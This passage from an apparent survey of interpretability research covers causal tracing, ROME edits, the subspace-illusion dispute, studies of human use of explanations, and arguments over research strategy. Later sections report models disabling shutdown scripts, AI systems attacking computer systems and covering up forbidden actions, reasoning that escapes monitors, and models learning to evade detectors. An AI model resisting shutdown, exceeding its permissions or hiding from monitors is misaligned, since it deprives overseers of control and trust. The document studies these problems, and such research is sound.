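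A method's failure on a toy model may depend on the model's simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found multiple rival explanations of a toy network, but left open whether the same would happen beyond toy models. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that at least some of the problem persists in larger models. But they could not list every possible circuit, and the circuits they found were more alike in what they computed than some of the rival explanations of the toy network.

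Extending such tests takes a lot of computing time. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours on graphics processors to extract their circuits from models that are tiny by current standards. The most capable models are also harder to study because most interpretability methods require direct access to a model's weights and activations, which, as Orgad and colleagues note, companies often keep private.

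## When success on a case and knowledge of the model come apart

Many researchers assume that knowing how a model works makes people better at fixing it, and that a successful fix is evidence of such knowledge, but both assumptions fail in some well-studied cases. The clearest cases concern how language models store facts. Experiments in which people use explanations to make decisions show a similar gap between knowing the model and succeeding at the task.

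### Locating a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
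2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the start, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one activation back to its clean value.

effect of an activation = P(right answer | restored) − P(right answer | corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer's activations at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

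Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it. Attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

### Editing a fact with ROME

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

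1. It computes a key k for the subject by averaging the MLP's activations over 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, while barely changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that k returns v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, with u chosen so that uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times uᵀq. ROME therefore sets u so that this change is small for keys from a sample of Wikipedia text.

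Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editing methods on 7,500 false facts. An edit should make the model prefer the false answer, even when the question is reworded, but should not change its answers about similar subjects.

| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
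| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's performance is impressive as a case-focused result. The other methods either failed on rewordings or damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects, and ROME largely avoided both problems.

Meng and colleagues also treated ROME's success at editing facts as evidence about the mechanism. They tried ROME at many combinations of layer and word position. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where causal tracing had found large effects. They took this as a sign that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

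### Where the fact is and where editing works

That comparison averaged over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it for each fact separately. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They traced each fact through the model's 28 layers and then tried editing it at nine of them. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

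They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If an edit raises the probability from 2% to 99%, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, scores should be higher at layers with large tracing effects. Hase and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores they could predict from each kind of information:

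| Information used | Variation in ROME's scores explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect for that fact | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer was known, the tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

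One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Tracing can't explain much variation among edits that nearly all succeed. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing methods and four other goals:

- making the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run
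- erasing the true fact
- strengthening the true fact
- making the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject

Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the last goal, which closely copies the set-up of causal tracing. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better.

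Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If they are right, causal tracing can correctly identify where a model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

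Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) edits the first MLP in a two-layer toy model because tracing gave it the higher score.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained in more detail how an edit can succeed even when it is made in the wrong place. They studied patching that changes a component's activations along only one direction.

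Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, it computes three hidden values and then a weighted sum:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third value affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

Suppose the network receives 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1). Researchers then patch in activations from a run on 5, which has hidden values of (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines the first and second values equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first value and 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

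The network now behaves exactly as if it had received 5, but the patch did not change the third value. Instead, it used variation in a disconnected value to activate a dormant one. Researchers who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records which name comes first, and tried two locations. One was the MLP in layer 8, which plays almost no part in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The other was the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which each component adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect on the answer, and also tried patching each location as a whole:

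| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction passed both checks, but the MLP direction failed both, because most of its effect depended on the disconnected part and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search evidently doesn't depend on a mechanism that the MLP has learned.

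They got a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL. They found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They then showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the intervention's rewrite score was below 0.001. They expect such directions to exist in many MLPs, whether or not those MLPs store the fact. If so, that would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere.

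### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Researchers who developed distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They think a direction that changes the output reveals something real about how the network represents information, even if part of that direction has no effect on its own.

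Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third hidden value is clearly the right answer. But when they removed the disconnected part of its direction and patched from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count this value as an illusion.

Removing part of a direction shortens it, and this result depends on Wu and colleagues' use of the shortened version. They note that the original code rescales the direction to its full length, and say this would make the result worse. But patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of exactly 5, so the third value passes. The supposedly illusory direction passes too, because only one direction in this network is connected to the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound in a larger model.

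Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments on real models. On the name task, the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure can sound impressive even when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead over the wrong name falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect still matters because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

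In the experiment on facts, the patches changed the answers, but each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only insert the answer "Rome", and would probably not work for any other fact. They want researchers to fit directions on many examples and test them on new ones.

The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task and found that patching in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, while patching in the MLP switched 4%. The evidence for the illusion in real models is weaker than the toy example suggests, because neither experiment combines a large effect with a direction that works on new examples. Even so, intervening in that MLP substantially moved GPT-2 Small's preferences, although neither team thinks the model normally does the name task through it.

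### Inferring a mechanism from a successful fix

Given these results, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Suppose ROME successfully changes a fact at layer 6. The chance of success might be 99% if layer 6 stores the fact and 96% if another layer does, because ROME works well throughout GPT-J. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, which raises a 50% belief that layer 6 stores the fact to only 51%.

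Researchers can get much better evidence by predicting what should fail. If only layer 6 stores a fact, an edit that works there should work less well at layer 20. If an MLP carries the information, patching the whole MLP should have an effect similar to patching the direction they found. Hase and colleagues note that many studies had checked a claimed location by intervening there and seeing whether behaviour changed. That check alone doesn't show whether the intervention would have worked as well elsewhere.

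Failure on a case also doesn't show that a method is wrong about the model. Causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit, but it may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact.

### What people can learn from an explanation

Explanations can also fail to help the people who use them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers with experiments on people and concluded that the measures in them all test knowledge of one of three things:

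- the right answer, such as whether a patient has cancer
- the model's answer, whether or not it is right
- the model's errors, or when its answer is wrong

Tests of the first and third are case-focused, because people who do well on them can make better decisions. Tests of the second measure knowledge of the model, but only of its behaviour.

Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation can improve people's knowledge of the model's answer but, without further assumptions, can't improve their knowledge of the right answer or of whether the model is wrong. The explanation comes entirely from the model, so if people can already see the model's answer and the model has made the best use of its information, the explanation contains nothing more about the right answer. People who know nothing about the subject should accept the model's answer every time.

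They illustrate this with an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation that highlights the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but the alien still can't judge whether the model is right.

Explanations can help because people usually know something about the task. If an explanation shows that a model relied on race to predict who will commit another crime, people may rightly distrust the prediction. Developers debugging a model are in an even better position because they often already know the right answer and need to learn only what the model is doing.

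The proof assumes that the model has no useful information beyond its answer. This assumption fails if the model gives an answer it internally represents as false. An explanation that revealed this could help even someone who knew nothing about the subject.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated model's answer, and the feature it supposedly relied on. They agreed with the model 71% of the time when the features were labelled "A" and "B", compared with 54% when they could see the real names.

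The explanation had a smaller effect. Seventy people thought, as the researchers expected, that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. Their agreement with the model's answers was 91% when the explanation fit these beliefs and 84% when it didn't, although the answers were the same. This shows that people judge explanations by what they already believe, but the experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether doing so makes their decisions more accurate.

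### Predicting what a model will do

Even people's knowledge of a model's answers is hard to improve. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from a table of personal details.

In one test, students studied examples of a model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other, they saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted whether a small change to the input would alter that answer. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

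Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on the changed inputs by 9.5 points. With five methods and several ways of dividing the data, chance could produce one or two such results, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons in its group. Students also made every prediction twice, so practice may explain part of the gains.

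The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. The students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods, but that combination produced no clear improvement.

### A proxy task that gave the wrong answer

Predicting a model's answers is a convenient proxy task for real decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two give the same results. They showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgments of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

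In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another group judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the fat content |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
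| Accuracy with photographs when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People preferred the photographs in the proxy task but the ingredient lists when they used the real system, so a designer who relied on the proxy task would have been wrong about what users prefer. Asking users of the real system would have led the designer to choose the lists, even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

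The researchers think effort explains the difference. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation. People who are making their own decision can ignore it, and may accept the AI's advice rather than work through a list of ingredients. When the researchers asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

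Explanations improved decisions overall. People judged the fat content correctly 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, so people given both advice and explanations still did no better than the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias.

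### Describing a model better without choosing better

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to choose the better of two models, a decision that developers face. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

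Some participants saw saliency maps from two popular methods. Others saw artificial "oracle" maps, which the researchers had designed to point as clearly as possible to the right choice. No kind of map produced a statistically significant improvement:

| Maps | Accuracy with maps on examples only | Accuracy with maps on examples and new images |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
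| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People who saw no maps scored 67.8%. Of those with oracle maps, 42% mentioned in their descriptions that one model responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without maps. More people in the oracle-map group had learned something true and relevant about the models, but the group's choices were not clearly better. Im and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the pattern but didn't realise how important it was.

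The study was small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each score, so it could easily have missed a useful gain. The better descriptions also appeared in only one of the two tasks. In the other, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. One important pattern was that blurring didn't change the answer when the model had originally detected no bus or train. Among participants without maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 13% of those with ordinary maps. The maps seem to have distracted people from it.

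### Where understanding did help

Causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit but a better guide to which word. It singled out the end of the subject's name, and ROME works better there on average than at other positions. Knowledge of GPT-2 Small's circuit also helped Makelov and colleagues. They knew which heads detect the repeated name and which heads use that information, so they looked for a direction between the two. The direction they found switched 75% of the model's answers.

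In both cases, the researchers knew something that showed where to intervene, but they could also have found this by trial and error. Meng and colleagues tested ROME at many positions and would have found the best one without any tracing. Wu and colleagues searched several locations in every layer of GPT-2 Small and found that layer 8 worked best. Understanding mainly saved the researchers a search, which is more useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, or when it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked.

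Explanations helped people most when they could check them against what they already knew. In one example from the food experiment, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The photographs it offered as similar meals showed fries, so anyone who recognised churros could see the mistake. A list of ingredients also exposes some errors, but people have to compare each item with the picture and work out how it affects the fat content.

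Debugging data works in a similar way. After a sparse autoencoder feature drew Smith and colleagues' attention to question marks, they could check their dataset and see that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They didn't need to know whether the language model used that feature, because the fault was visible in the data.

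## How researchers choose which kind of study to run

Researchers rarely have time to run both kinds of study on every finding, so they must decide whether to start with a task or with a claim about the model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for starting with tasks. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied by defending curiosity, and Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. A year later, Anthropic's team announced that it had moved from that goal towards work that would benefit safety sooner.

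### Starting with a task

Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer entire networks. It gave up this goal because complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, while partial ones had already proved useful. The team thinks that a network's behaviour depends partly on legible structure and partly on a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on understanding those rules.

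The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, the goal that a project should ultimately serve, such as catching a future AI system that secretly works against its developers. Nobody can test this directly because the system doesn't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy would make them more confident of progress toward the real goal.

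The team's own work on sparse autoencoders lacked such a task for months. Researchers reduced the reconstruction error, but they couldn't say how low it needed to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more by trying autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods usually worked better.

Researchers can also overfit to a proxy task. Suppose they test a lie detector on transcripts in which the model writes "I should lie now" before it lies. A detector that recognises only such admissions will score very well but miss every model that lies without one. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal, and to change the task if it does.

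This approach still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit. Researchers may explore freely in a setting that seems likely to matter for several reasons, but at the end they have to show that their findings help with some task, which they can choose afterwards. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who have found no task by the deadline may extend it once. Researchers have produced their most complete explanations in toy models, GPT-2 Small and models with planted flaws, but the team holds projects in these settings to a higher standard because these models' quirks may not generalise.

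The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first. In one investigation, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested instead that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied, and they stopped there without looking inside it. The same clarification may not work for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

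Researchers who offer a method need to compare it with baselines, usually on a task relevant to safety. Researchers who offer an understanding of some phenomenon need to derive nontrivial predictions and test them, and the phenomenon has to matter for safety. The team thinks most useful contributions today concern methods, because current models differ so much from future ones that few facts about current models are directly useful. It values its own study of how models recognise familiar names mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can help researchers make discoveries.

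Stephen Casper, whom Orgad and colleagues cite on the harm done by weak evaluation, argued in 2023 that a study can follow the scientific method and still be useless to an engineer. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron detects dogs and correctly predicts that it will respond more to pictures of dogs than to other pictures. Casper would still want to see that removing the neuron makes the network fail on dogs and only on dogs. A careful model-focused researcher would want to see this too, so an engineer's standard and a scientist's can be closer than Casper suggests.

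### Keeping the tools and losing the understanding

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks this approach combines the disadvantages of both kinds of work. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then have to beat competitors who don't. Projects survive by improving the chosen measure, so one that teaches people something but loses to a simple prompt is dropped. The blogger fears that eventually nobody will ask separately what a project taught them, and urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

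Its main example is a tool that translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of a language model. They trained one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description, and rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. As yogesh points out, the developers acknowledge that the first copy might describe things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

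The post concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety measure. The evidence that it fails as a safety measure is weak. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model with a hidden objective, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas the one human team without that data failed in Anthropic's earlier auditing game. The criticism of the tool as an explanation is much stronger. The developers checked their case studies with independent methods, which is sensible because the tool's output may be invented.

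Google DeepMind has a partial answer to the general complaint. The team counts a correct prediction as success on a proxy task, so a project can succeed by showing that its explanation is right. Only projects that offer a method have to beat baselines. But the team also believes that most valuable projects offer methods, so most of the work it favours would face the competition that worries yogesh.

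### Starting with understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons for trying to understand networks completely. One is that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, especially if a model may be hiding its aims. Gao compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and many attempts can still leave the programmer confused or misled. A debugger, which lets programmers inspect the program directly, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

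Gao's other reason is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably look very different from current models. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again. Similarly, developers can better predict which changes would break a safety method if they know why it works.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards such an ambitious goal without defining full understanding, contrary to the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether they are getting closer. They can write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions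 and can gradually tighten them. Gao admits that this creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, where each head has 64 channels, with circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. The comparison somewhat favours the newer circuits, since OpenAI trained those models to be easier to interpret. Gao also concedes that randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits. The next aim is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable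 GPT-2.

Newer work suggests that ordinary models may also be easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had once seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, by contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model.

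If that is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would be far from fully understanding the network, because they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce each behaviour.

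A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding of a model is possible. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, it requires more detail than a person could hold. Allowing unlimited time for each question doesn't solve this, because the person must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer, which again requires all the detail. Even answers that are probably right are difficult to get, because models contain backup heads and heads that work against the answer, and researchers who settle for such answers are doing something close to pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still likes most of the research that Gao describes and expects much of it to apply to future systems.

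Another commenter defends the ambition on the grounds that using a simpler method, such as a detector, to improve a model also rewards the model for hiding whatever the detector looks for. This happens more slowly when developers use the detector's signal only to select among finished models instead of training on it, but it still happens. Developers who understood the cause of a problem could correct it directly, which might be harder for the model to evade. That is a reason to aim for more than a detector, but not evidence that researchers will succeed before they need the result.

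### Curiosity without a task

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues from the history of glassmaking. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which let people with poor sight keep working. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo built a better one the next year, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary after he showed that it revealed ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter and evidence that the Earth is one planet among several.

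Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. People have had only one clear example of rational thought, their own, and now have a second that they can take apart and inspect. Researchers may be able to turn long-standing philosophical questions about what thinking, belief and meaning are into scientific ones. Bau doesn't reject practical work, but thinks that helping people learn from AI, so that they continue to understand the world, is more important than either pure science or catching deceptive models.

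A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had spent years on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help to settle them. Bau agreed, edited the essay, and added that some questions matter more than others. The corrected story is still an argument for work without a practical task, but it also supports asking researchers which question they hope to answer. Because it is a single famous success, it doesn't show how often curiosity leads to a discovery. Estimating that would also require counting the people who looked at something for no practical reason and found nothing.

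### Judging work by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to evaluate interpretability by its actionability, which is how far its findings lead people to make decisions that they would not otherwise have made. The decisions have to serve some goal outside interpretability. Actionability has two dimensions:

- Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify an action. "This could inform safety research" is at the low end, and exact instructions are at the high end.
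- Validation is how well they have shown that the action works.

The circuit in GPT-2 Small scores low on both concreteness and testing, although Orgad and colleagues value it as groundwork. Some proposals for making AI models cheaper to train are concrete but untested. A project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters scores high on both.

The right test depends on who will act on the results. Developers who want to change a model should compare the method with prompting and fine-tuning. Doctors who use a model's advice need explanations that improve their decisions and stay much the same when the analysis is repeated. Regulators need methods that people outside the field can follow and that cost less than blunt measures such as pausing a model's release. Few projects meet these standards yet. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability,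 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

Bau's argument is an obvious objection, since nobody knows in advance which findings will lead to useful actions. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to track actionability, but don't require every project to have a use. Their full list of criteria also includes faithfulness, so a project that improves a model for the wrong reasons shouldn't meet all of them. But their final checklist covers baselines, generality, side effects and usefulness to the audience. A researcher who followed only the checklist could skip testing whether the explanation is true, which is what yogesh fears.

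Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, combines the approaches in a different order. According to Google DeepMind, his team picks an interesting behaviour and tries probes, features and steering on it until they understand it. They can often then turn that understanding into a practical result. Lindsey considers tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and worries about focusing on them too much. Google DeepMind regards his team as unusually successful at exploration, and advises most other researchers to set stricter limits on it.

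### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had substantially changed its focus over the past year. Its main project had been to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Gao had named the team's work on tracing circuits as one route to full understanding. The team now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at various levels of detail.

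One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore more urgently need monitors that read activations.

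The other main reason to run model-focused studies is to explain real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To learn why, investigators need to find out what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. These investigations have a practical purpose, but they succeed only if their claims about the model are true, so model-focused studies are still needed under Anthropic's new priorities.

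### Where the positions conflict

Part of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Google DeepMind thinks it may be fairly soon, while the commenter who defended Gao thinks it is plausibly more than a few years away. The commenter would call a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort with a lot of help from AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task-first project has a 50% chance of producing 1 unit of benefit within a year, while an attempt at full understanding has a 5% chance of producing 30 units but takes eight years. If both finish in time to be useful, their expected benefits are 0.5 and 1.5 units, so the longer project is three times as good. The short project is better if there is less than a one-in-three chance that results in eight years will still be useful. Two people who value understanding equally can therefore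 choose different projects because they disagree about that chance. AI systems that can do most of the work of a replication, such as Mechanist, may shorten the eight years.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can plan a useful discovery. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Interpretability has a few modest examples of unplanned discoveries that proved useful. Orgad and colleagues describe how the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue patterns in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of network.

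The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team wants some researchers to continue this work but thinks too many already do it, because they find it the most appealing, though it admits that this is hard to judge. It is recommending what the next researcher should do, so its advice can be right even if Bau is right about the value of curiosity.

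Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about future systems from success on today's tasks. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. Gao expects large differences and thinks an understanding of models will carry over better than a method that merely works. Google DeepMind doubts this, since much of what researchers have learned about the internals of particular models hasn't transferred well either.

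The past year has provided some evidence for each side. Reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown in 2025, but the same method may reveal less about models that do more of their reasoning without words. Gao's warning that simple methods can stop working was reasonable. But the models that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are still language models, and if a monitor fails, developers can try replacing it with one that reads activations, without waiting for a complete theory.

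### A worked choice: a probe said to detect deception

Suppose a team has trained a probe on a language model's activations and says the probe detects deception. The team needs a different study to support each of its three plans: using the probe to monitor the model, publishing a paper about how the model represents deception, and relying on the probe again next year.

Before deploying the probe, the team needs a case-focused study under realistic conditions. The most important of these is that deception may be rare. With invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, and that the probe catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest responses. A slower classifier, which reads the full text, has the same error rates. The team could use either alone, or have the classifier check only the responses that the probe flags:

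| Monitor | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Responses the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 81 | 100 | 10,089 |

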